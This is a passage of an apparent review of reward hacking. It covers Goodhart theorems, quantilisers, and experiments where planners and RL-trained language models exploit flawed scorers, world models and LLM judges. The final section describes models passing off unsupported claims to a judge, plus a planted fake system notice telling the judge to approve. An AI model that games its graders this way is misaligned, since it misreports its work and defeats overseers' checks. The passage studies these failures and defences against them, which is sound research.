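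This hope fails if the score has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of high scores shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that there are then policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. The construction makes scores above some large number $t$ occur with probability $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average. Suppose the base policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in 100 adds at least about 10 to the average score and requires a divergence of only 0.15. With $t$ equal to a million, the same gain requires a divergence of about 0.0003. With a normal distribution, the required divergence would grow as $t$ increases, because extreme scores are so much rarer.

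If true value has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, the high scores in this construction come from error. The average score can grow without limit while the average true value ends up no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but the term means only that optimisation fails to raise true value, not that it causes a disaster. The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may well produce a different one.

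If the true value and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues find a similar contrast for a planner that accepts any plan scoring above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold.

These results describe the limit as the number of plans grows without bound, and smaller searches can behave differently. The glitchy scorer's error never exceeds 10 and is independent of true value, so the favourable theorem applies to it. The true value of the chosen plan eventually rises without limit, but only after falling from 2.3 to 1.4 as the number of plans increases from 100 to 1,000.

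Selection can also favor errors when their size depends on a plan's true value. Suppose the true value is standard normal, and the scorer makes errors only on mediocre plans, those with a true value between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The scorer is unbiased for every true value, and all the tails are light. But as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted plans goes to 0. A score of 6 requires either a plan six standard deviations above the average or a mediocre plan with an error of about three standard deviations, and the second is far more common.

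Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) and 16,000 texts from a language model. The score distributions were mostly close to normal, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with very high scores. A policy that used the best string they found in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 but would raise average reward by less than 0.03. Since Gao and colleagues had nevertheless seen true performance fall under heavy optimisation, Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are not independent in practice.

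Limiting the score to a fixed range rules out a heavy tail of extreme errors, but it doesn't remove ordinary gaps. The doorway judge's scores are already limited in this way, and it still has the gap behind the sofa.

### When a proxy can never mislead

A stricter approach is to ask which proxies, or stand-ins for the true reward, are safe however hard the planner searches. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

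$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, improving a policy by the proxy can never make it worse by the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can't leave its choice of rooms to chance. It becomes hackable if the robot may also toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. That policy is worth 0.5 by both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 by the proxy and 1 by the true reward, so the two measures rank these policies in opposite order.

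Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A reward is trivial on a set of policies if it gives them all the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. If the set contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities, then any unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards must be equivalent. The theorem covers the set of all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It also covers the set of policies within some margin of the best return and the set of nearly deterministic policies.

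A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action, with later visits discounted. The return is therefore a linear function of these discounted visit counts. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one and lowers the other. In an open set of visit counts, such a change can be made small enough to stay within the set.

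A finite set of policies may have no member in the troublesome direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is a proxy that is non-trivial, unhackable and not equivalent to the true reward. This covers the set of all deterministic policies, which is finite because they assume finitely many states and actions. A later paper adds the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Some infinite sets that contain no open set also allow such a proxy, and others don't. The existence of these proxies doesn't make it likely that a reward learned from examples will be one of them, and Skalse and colleagues think that rewards learned this way are almost certainly hackable.

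### Errors in the planner's predictions

A planner relies on its predictions as well as its scores. Even if the robot identified tidy rooms perfectly, it could choose a bad plan because it wrongly predicted that a tower of boxes would stay up. That mistake would be in its model of the world, not its concept of tidiness.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats this case the same way. A transition model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Two transition models, such as the planner's and the real one, are exploitable relative to a task and a set of policies if one policy in the set is better than another under the first model but worse under the second. Any such reversal between two ways of valuing policies is a value inversion, and hackability is the case where the rewards cause the reversal.

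The paper's main theorem covers both cases. It assumes a finite number of states, all reachable, a finite number of actions, at least two, and a discount factor below 1. If two value functions are non-trivial and not equivalent, every policy set that contains an open set also contains a value inversion. A transition model is therefore exploitable on such a set if its errors change the ranking of policies but it still distinguishes between some of them.

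The argument of Skalse and colleagues does not carry over directly, because returns are linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares the directions in which the two value functions rise fastest at each policy. If these directions ever differ, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. If they agree throughout even a small region, the two rankings must agree everywhere, because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. This would contradict the assumption that the two are not equivalent.

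The paper shows with a counterexample that the guarantee that a safe proxy exists does not extend to finite sets of policies. The example has two states, two actions and three policies. Whatever happens in the world, one policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0, and the third falls in between. Every model therefore ranks the three policies correctly, so there is no non-equivalent pair of models that could be safe. The guarantee fails for this reason alone, which makes the failure harmless.

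The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead a planner can safely look. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any state and action, measured as the difference in the probability of an event. If the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

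then no two policies exist that the models rank in opposite orders by more than $\varepsilon$ each. For $\varepsilon = 1$, a model with $\delta = 0.01$ has a safe horizon of 11 steps, and one with $\delta = 0.0001$ has a safe horizon of 101. A hundredfold improvement in the worst prediction thus allows the planner to look about nine times as far ahead. The formula depends on the worst prediction anywhere, so, as with the glitchy scorer, good average accuracy does not protect the planner.

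### What the theorems leave open about a particular agent

A value inversion is a pair of policies, and an agent may never compare the two or come near either. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, even though no one expects training to find such policies. Real agents do not search every possible plan, so applying the theorems to a particular agent requires knowing which plans it generates and how it compares them.

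The theorems also don't account for the size of the disagreement. If each of the three rooms is truly worth 1 and the proxy values the kitchen at 1.001, the pair is hackable once chance is allowed, but following the proxy can never lose more than 0.001. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theoretical results on wrong objectives typically don't distinguish catastrophes from merely suboptimal outcomes. They propose comparing an agent's performance with what would have happened without it. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below that baseline, but a catastrophe would have to undo much of what people have built up.

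### Searching less hard

If long searches select large errors, one remedy is to search less. A planner with the glitchy scorer does better when it searches 100 plans than when it searches 1,000. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the chosen plans' scores keep rising while their true value falls.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more systematic method in a paper that the institute announced in *New paper* (2015). Her quantiliser starts from a base distribution over plans, such as the plans that people tend to make. It ranks these plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their base probabilities. No plan can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution $\pi_0$. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, this gives

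$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

The designers do not need to know what the cost is. If people's plans ruin a carpet once in 10,000 attempts, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ ruins one at most once in 1,000. *Explained simply quantilizers* presents Taylor's optimality theorem as the important part of her work. The theorem is that no other method does better if all one knows about the cost is that the base policy's expected cost is bounded. *When to use quantilization* explains that a quantiliser achieves the highest expected score among all policies with the same limit on how much more likely any plan may become.

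The glitchy scorer shows how the bound works. With random plans as the base distribution and $q$ set to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the chance of picking an overrated plan is about 1%, 10% and 100%, and the average true value is about 1.7, 2.4 and 0. The best setting depends on how rare the glitches are, which the designers may not know. With the noisy scorer, caution only lowers the value achieved. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ achieves about 2.4, while picking the best of 10,000 plans achieves 3.4. Quantilising also has to apply to whole plans. If a robot quantilises each of 20 successive actions with $q = 0.1$, the factor of 10 in the bound can grow to $10^{20}$.

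A KL penalty also keeps a policy near its base, but it limits the average logarithm of the change in probability, whereas a quantiliser limits how much any plan's probability can increase. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ has a KL divergence of at most $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Suppose the base policy causes some disaster once in a million attempts. The quantiliser causes it at most once in 100,000, but a policy subject only to a KL limit of 2.3 could cause it about one time in five if the scorer rated the disaster highly enough. The KL method, however, fits easily into ordinary training and can make a few very good but rare plans common.

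A limit on divergence also limits how much the planner can improve true value. If true value is standard normal under the base policy, a KL divergence of $d$ can raise its average by at most $\sqrt{2d}$, or about 2.1 when $d = 2.3$. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that methods that make an agent optimise less strongly are unlikely to be worthwhile, because they restrict its planning even where the score is right.

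## What planners do with learned scores in experiments

Theory doesn't settle how much a real planner loses to errors in its learned score. Researchers have measured this loss by having planners search for plans that score well, then checking those plans against the true reward. All of these planners seek gaps in the score because they are programmed to choose plans by score, so the question is how often they reach one and how much true reward they lose when they do.

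### Two early results

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a game inside a simulation that a neural network had learned. Monsters at the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The network learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict what the player would see next and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then tuned a small controller to survive as long as possible in the simulation. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting in some simulated games, or that put out fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the simulation's hidden states, which made such flaws easier to find.

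Making the simulation more random improved the controllers' performance in the real game. With the least random version, controllers survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, where a player that moves at random survives for 210. With a more random version, they survived for 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game, above the 750 needed to solve the task. The least random version is an extreme case because its monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so controllers didn't have to search for the flaw.

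In 2022, Gao and colleagues traced how the loss develops as optimisation continues. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. Smaller reward models learned from its comparisons of answers. The researchers then optimised language models against the smaller reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-$n$). The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the true reward followed the curves

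$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and on the method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose its form from experiments with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. That is a smaller step than it sounds, since $d$ only grows from 2.4 to 3.2. More training data for the reward model led to a higher true reward and less decline. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more, as one might have expected. Its true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the difference between score and true reward was about the same.

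Later work has tested planners that search afresh every time they act. Many of them show the same decline, but some don't.

### Harder search against a learned reward

The most detailed study is that of Bakshi and Bose, whose robot arm failed to open its drawer once the planner searched hard enough. The planner's 256 candidates are noisy variants of the plan of a cloned policy, a network that imitates recorded behaviour. The method, model predictive path integral control or MPPI, gives plan $i$, with predicted return $\hat J_i$, a weight

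$$w_i \propto \exp(\hat J_i/\lambda).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the temperature, which is lower for harder search. If one plan's predicted return is 1 higher than another's, it gets 1.4 times the weight at $\lambda=3$, the gentle setting, and about $10^{43}$ times the weight at $\lambda=0.01$, the hard setting. Hard search therefore comes close to picking the plan with the top score. In the main experiments the planner predicted movements with the true simulator, so any loss that would not occur with a perfect scorer comes from the learned scorer.

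In the five main tasks, one simulated walking robot had to run, another had to hop, and a simulated arm had to open a drawer, slide a plate and open a window. For the walking robots, crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips, and their choices matched the true reward on 73% of the running pairs and 64% of the hopping pairs. For the arm, a simulated teacher that made occasional mistakes labelled up to 2,000 pairs. Bakshi and Bose labelled several hundred arm pairs themselves without knowing the true reward. The table gives the average true return over 10 or 20 runs.

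| Planner | Running | Hopping | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planning | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

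In all five columns, hard search against the learned scorer did worse than gentle search and worse than the cloned policy, which does not plan. With a perfect scorer, hard search beat the cloned policy on everything except hopping, where the robot often fell over later than the 20 steps the planner could look ahead. Harder search against a learned scorer helped only on the window-opening task, where it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392. More labels made search safe in some cases. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948, but the plate return still fell from 977 to 319.

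Bakshi and Bose plotted true return against the same distance $d$ that Gao and colleagues had used, and a curve of the form $ad-bd^2$ fitted each task fairly well. True return rose and then fell for the walking robots, fell from the start in the drawer and plate tasks, and rose throughout in the window task. Because true return doesn't always improve before it declines, an engineer who begins with gentle search and watches for a peak may already be past it.

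Other set-ups gave similar results. When the planner used a learned model of the robot's movements instead of the true simulator, harder search still lowered the return, from 377 to 255 for running and from 842 to 650 for the drawer. The planner exploited a scorer based on camera images more severely than the one that used positions directly, and it opened the drawer in only one of 10 runs. With a scorer trained on 500 pairs, choosing the best of $N$ single actions, as some robot systems now do, did worse than taking one noisy action when $N$ was 16 or more. With 2,000 pairs it did better at every $N$.

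### Two patterns of failure, and no warning

The scorer trained on human labels had the highest accuracy in the study, 97% on pairs held back from training, yet the planner exploited it fastest as the search grew harder. Gentle search was still safe, but at a temperature of 0.1 the drawer already stayed shut in every run. The failure came from the 55 of 300 pairs that the person could not tell apart. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well with 55 random pairs removed. With the 55 difficult pairs removed instead, it never opened the drawer. A planner compares variants of one plan, so its scorer must rank nearly identical cases correctly, and the human labels left those cases out. On the plate task, however, human labels held up much better under hard search than synthetic labels on the same 300 pairs,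 with a return of 1,066 against 499.

Bakshi and Bose distinguished two patterns of failure by how the learned scorer rated the episodes the robot actually executed. With synthetic labels on the drawer task, this rating rose as the true return fell. The arm moved into a corner of the workspace outside the training data and stayed there, receiving a high score. In the drawer runs with human labels, and on the plate task, the rating fell along with the true return. Each plan scored well when the planner chose it, but the planner revised its choice at every step and the robot never achieved the predicted return. In those drawer runs, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle.

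Only the first pattern is clearly a case of reaching a gap, because the robot ends up somewhere good by the learned concept. The second resembles the optimiser's curse repeated at every step, and the robot ends up somewhere bad by both standards. Bakshi and Bose offer these explanations as interpretations of the data, not as proven mechanisms.

Accuracy on held-back pairs gave no warning because it measures the scorer on the wrong cases. For gentle search, the change in the average true return $J$ of the plans, weighted as the planner weights them, is approximately

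$$\sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma_J\,d,$$

where $\sigma_J$ is the spread of true returns among the planner's 256 proposals and $\rho$ is the correlation between their learned and true returns. This formula predicted the measured initial slope to within 6% in eleven of thirteen settings. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels was right on 88% of held-back pairs, but its correlation on the proposals was 0.07. The hopping scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 on individual steps of the labelled data, yet it reached 0.66 on the proposals. An engineer who wants to know whether search is safe therefore has to test the scorer on plans that the planner itself proposes, and on the states to which those plans lead.

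### Searching inside a learned model of the world

Planners also exploit errors in a learned world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if an inaccurate world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some faulty reward function reverses it in the same way under the true dynamics. One such reward is the difference between how often the two policies take each action in each state. But a faulty reward can also cause reversals that no faulty world model can. Experiments with world models therefore show what a search does with errors, but not how often a learned concept has such errors.

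Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that receive a picture of the goal and look for actions whose predicted outcome resembles it. The planner draws 300 sequences of actions, keeps the best 30, draws new sequences around those and repeats. The researchers executed the current plan after every round. In a task where the agent must pass through a door between two rooms, 56% of the plans worked after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. They tested thirteen combinations of planner, task and world model. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%.

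These numbers come from a single long search, and the planner does better in normal use. The standard protocol for the door task stops the search after 10 rounds, just before the plans get worse, and then plans again from wherever the agent has ended up. Under that protocol, the same planner solved 88% of the problems by its second plan. Even with replanning, though, a planner on a task with a robot arm and a cube gained 11 percentage points from a check against faulty plans.

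Some failures that look like exploitation come from poor search. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept three world models fixed and changed only how the planner draws its candidates. Each step of these models covers five actions. The original planner draws the five independently, so they largely cancel out, while the new one draws a single action and repeats it five times. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55% of the original failures were not due to the model. Some of those may still have involved exploitation, because the figure includes any failure that another planner could avoid, even if the original planner chose a plan that the model overrated. But on the 24 tasks that the researchers examined closely, the original planner's movements all stayed within the range of the training data, so it had probably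 missed good plans that the model would have rated correctly.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested whether a more powerful optimiser exploits a world model more. Younger's planner repeatedly solves a simplified version of the problem by convex optimisation, using the slopes of the learned networks. He compared it with two planners that sample random action sequences, on tasks where a small robot must reach goals without touching hazards. Predicted return exceeded actual return by about 2 points for all the planners, and at the shortest horizon the average gap ranged only from 2.05 to 2.19. Giving the sampling planners 128 times as many sequences also had little effect. On the easier task, one planner's average reward rose from 0.87 to 1.15 and the other's stayed at about 0.95.

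An error of 2 points is large relative to rewards of that size. Younger attributes it to the value function learning to estimate the return from the better actions in the data, so much of the error would occur even without search. All his planners searched, so the experiment can't separate the effect of search from the effect of how the value function learns. It is evidence against the idea that optimising with gradients must be worse than sampling.

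### What separates the cases

Coverage of the data matters a great deal, but search can still help outside the labelled data. In the drawer task, the initial effect of search turned from harmful to helpful at about 1,200 labels. In the window task, most of the states the robot visited lay outside the labelled data even without search, and searching still helped. Bakshi and Bose attribute the difference to how much return is lost by trying something new. In the window task, random changes to the cloned plan lowered true return by only 0.33 standard deviations on average, and choosing by the learned score gained 0.7 to 1.0. In the other tasks, the changes lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and choosing by score recovered only part of that loss.

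Training data can also cover the right cases but contain errors. Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the door task to a mistake in the published training data, where the stored positions move half as far as the images show. The planner exploited this mistake by choosing actions that were too large. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose from 39% to 82%.

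The source of the candidate plans also matters, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed in *CriticJEPA* with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. In each of the same 300 situations, they executed eight plans from each of three sources and compared the outcomes with the predictions of one fixed world model. Optimism in the table is how much farther from its target the robot ended up than the model predicted. A random choice would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time.

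| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with real outcomes | Best plan chosen | Average optimism | Real error of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search against the model | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Network that proposes plans for the goal | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model's scores separated good plans from bad ones unless the plans came from a long search against the model itself. Some loss of ranking accuracy is natural, because plans that have survived the same selection have similar scores and are hard to rank. The scores' high optimism shows that the search also moved towards the model's errors. The first 10 gradient steps reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 steps it was 23.4, even though the predicted error had kept falling. Recorded actions were ranked most accurately but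 gave the worst result, because they were not aimed at the current goal and accurate ranking can't make up for poor options.

How the planner turns scores into an action makes a similar difference. Yin and colleagues' main planner executes an average of the 30 best-scoring candidates. They also tried held actions in a planner that executes only the best one. On a block-pushing task, 35.4% of the single-candidate planner's movements left the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for the averaging planner. The states the single-candidate planner reached were four times as far from the goal as the model had predicted. Averaging cancels out many of the extremes in individual candidates.

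A longer horizon gives errors more time to build up. If every predicted step adds an error of $\varepsilon$ to the agent's position, and the reward is off by as much as the position, the total reward error after $H$ steps is $\varepsilon(1+2+\dots+H)=\varepsilon H(H+1)/2$. That is $55\varepsilon$ for 10 steps and $210\varepsilon$ for 20. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a similar quadratic bound, in which the reward model's own error grows only linearly with the horizon. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns for a simulated pendulum that swings itself upright, and gives a short horizon and replanning at every step as the probable reasons. In Younger's study, optimism rose only from about 2.1 at 10 steps to about 2.5 at 30, but each horizon had its own world model, so the difference may not be due to the horizon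 alone. A very short horizon is also risky, as the hopping robot's falls show.

### What restraints gained and what they cost

Several remedies keep the planner close to demonstrated behaviour. Bakshi and Bose derive one from a bound on how far a learned score can mislead. Let $w_i$ be the weight of plan $i$ relative to equal weighting, $s=\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}$ the distance the planner has moved from equal weighting, and $\sigma$ the spread of the scorer's errors across the $N$ proposals. Then

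$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\text{predicted gain}-\sigma s.$$

Picking the top plan out of 256 gives $s\approx16$. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top plan scores about 2.8 above the average. With $\sigma=0.5$, however, the bound subtracts 8, so it does not guarantee that this plan is better than average. The safest planner chooses the weights that maximize the right-hand side of the bound, and it does not search when $\sigma$ is at least as large as the spread of the scores.

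The researchers estimated $\sigma$ from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, which they ranked by true return. With this rule, the arm succeeded in every run of the drawer and plate tasks and achieved 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return. That is much better than hard search, but running the cloned policy without a planner would have been better still. With the scorer trained on human labels, the planner never searched under this rule. The rule also lost part of the possible gain in the window task.

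A robot in a real home would need a person to rank those 100 pairs. When one of the researchers did so for the scorer trained on his own labels, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. The other researcher's rankings gave 10 out of 10, with hardly any search. Both people called about 70% of the pairs ties, which left only the easy pairs and made the scorer look more reliable than it was. Correcting for ties raised the first researcher's result to 10 out of 10. No such correction can reveal a mistake that the scorer and the person checking it share.

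Simpler limits had mixed effects. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, keeping every action within the range of the training data raised success in the door task from 39% to 52% but lowered it slightly in two other tasks. In the cube task, the limit did not exclude the faulty plans because they combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly. Stopping the search at its best round gave 56% success in the door task. Liu and colleagues had more success by changing where the search starts. Their planner takes proposals from a network trained on recorded behaviour, improves each with five gradient steps that penalise moving far from the proposal, and uses the world model to choose among the results. In the maze, it reached the goal in 89% of episodes, compared with 68% for long gradient search, and used about a twenty-sixth of the computation. This method needs an extra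 network for every level of the planner and depends on recordings that contain useful behaviour.

Another common remedy is pessimism, in which engineers train several scorers and subtract a penalty where they disagree, because they expect disagreement to mark unfamiliar cases. Subtracting one standard deviation across five scorers raised the return of hard search in the drawer task from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels. But with human labels, the drawer opened in only one of 10 runs, and in the plate task the return was slightly lower than without the penalty. The scorers had learned from the same labels and shared many mistakes, so their disagreement understated the spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Pessimism seems to help when the planner meets unfamiliar cases, but to do little when all the scorers make the same mistake. Tian and colleagues found a similar partial benefit in world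 models, where penalising disagreement among five predictors raised success in the door task from 39% to 61%.

Tian and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar states by applying several novelty scores to the predicted outcomes of plans, but none separated working plans from failed ones much better than chance. The search had selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked like the goal, so even the failed plans had predicted outcomes that looked normal. Checking plans for consistency worked better. A small network learned from real recordings to infer, from two successive states, the sum of the actions between them. The planner then penalised any plan whose actions did not match what this network inferred from the plan's predicted states. Success rose from 39% to 76% in the door task and from 64% to 79% in the cube task, and planning took at most 3.1% longer. The check gave no significant gain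 in planners that already had little trouble, and in one block-pushing task success fell from 67% to 52%.

Labelling the states that the planner reaches helped most in the study by Bakshi and Bose. They applied half of their 500 synthetic labels to ordinary recordings and half to episodes produced by a planner using a first version of the scorer. Under hard search, this raised the return in the drawer task from 504 to 834. Adding the pessimistic ensemble raised it to 975, about as good as with 2,000 ordinary labels, so planning outperformed the cloned policy even with few labels. However, the labels came from the simulated teacher, and people may find such episodes harder to compare.

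The planner also has to visit bad states before anyone can label them, which is a serious problem when a bad state is a car crash. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses weaker drivers and deliberate disturbances to cause the failures in a simulator, while an expert program labels each state with the right action and its value. The system then keeps updating its predictions of movement, reward and collision risk from its own driving. Its estimates of long-term value stay fixed during this stage, because only the expert can correct them. Updating the reward and risk predictions as well as the movement predictions reduced every type of collision, and the system completed 95% of its routes on a standard driving test, more than any competing method.

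## Loopholes found by trial and loopholes found by foresight

The robot arm that moved into a corner instead of opening its drawer had never earned a reward for going there. Its planner found the loophole by foresight, choosing the movement because it predicted a high score. A policy can also find a loophole by trial, when it happens to do something faulty, earns a reward and then does it more often. Researchers have studied loopholes found by trial in more detail, and they can partly predict which one a policy will find first.

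### What reward can reinforce

A gap that the policy never stumbles on has no effect on training. Lyu and colleagues turn this into a prediction. Consider some faulty pattern of answer, such as a lone opening brace. Its propensity $p$ is the share of the policy's responses that fit the pattern before training begins. Its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it as correct. If the policy gives $N$ responses in each training step, the expected number of rewarded responses per step is

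$$E = N\,p\,f,$$

which they call the pattern's exposure.

In one experiment, a language model gave 256 responses to mathematics problems per training step. In 2.13% of them, or about 5.5 per step, it did no mathematics and announced that its advanced algorithms had found the correct answer. The judge accepted 61% of these announcements, so their exposure, the number accepted per step, was about 3.3. In another 0.59% of responses, or about 1.5 per step, the model claimed that its answer followed from certain theorems but didn't give any. The judge accepted 90% of these claims, for an exposure of about 1.4. The model exploited the algorithm announcements first, starting at step 60, as their exposures would suggest. Someone who had audited only the judge would have expected it to start with the theorem claims, because the judge accepted those at a higher rate.

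### A test with planted loopholes

The model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and its only reward was the judge's verdict. A separate program checked which answers were correct but did not affect training. The fourteen patterns that Lyu and colleagues tracked also included random characters, the single word "True" and a fake system notice telling the judge to approve.

Without intervention, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses to the candidate problems fitted any of the patterns, so combined exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted all 19. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with junk so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the model and rotated these percentages among the patterns, so that a pattern that was rare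 in one version was common in another while the judge's rating of it stayed the same.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Four judges each graded three runs on hard problems and three on easy ones. Three more judges each graded three runs on hard problems only. The other three runs used a model without planted junk. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by five percentage points in two successive checks.

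Planners exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs it had neither. Planners did not exploit any pattern in the runs without planted junk.

For ten further runs, the researchers recorded their predictions before training. Four repeated earlier runs but added a rule that blocked one pattern. The other six used models with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other.

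| Basis for predicting the first exploited pattern | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Runs with one pattern blocked (4) | Runs with two planted patterns (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Exposure has less of an advantage over false-positive rate in predicting which patterns the model will exploit at all. In the runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 94% of the time.

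No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. Of the 21 runs that combined planted junk with hard problems, 13 had a pattern at or above that level, and 12 of those led to exploitation. The other eight did not. Higher exposure also meant earlier exploitation. The step $t$ at which the first pattern took off followed

$$t \approx \frac{281}{E^{1.03}},$$

so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. By the time a pattern took off, it had collected between 234 and 804 rewards. This is what one would expect if the model stumbles on a pattern and needs a few hundred rewards to make it a habit.

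A judge's accuracy did not reliably predict whether the model would exploit it. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, graded the model's ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the original. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. Ordinary answers contain hardly any junk, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of how a judge will treat a lone brace. The largest judge, with 35 billion parameters, accepted the brace on 84.7% of problems, though it rejected almost everything else.

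### Rare loopholes take longer

If the fitted curve also held for much rarer patterns, one with an exposure of 0.03 would take off after roughly 10,000 steps. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and a rare pattern may well disappear before then. But it raises the possibility that the runs without planted junk were too short.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) supports that interpretation. The company trained a language model with a billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. "Forgotten" was in 7.8% of the stories at the start and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16%, and after 100 steps it was in 47.7% of the stories and still becoming more common. Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity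 is safe.

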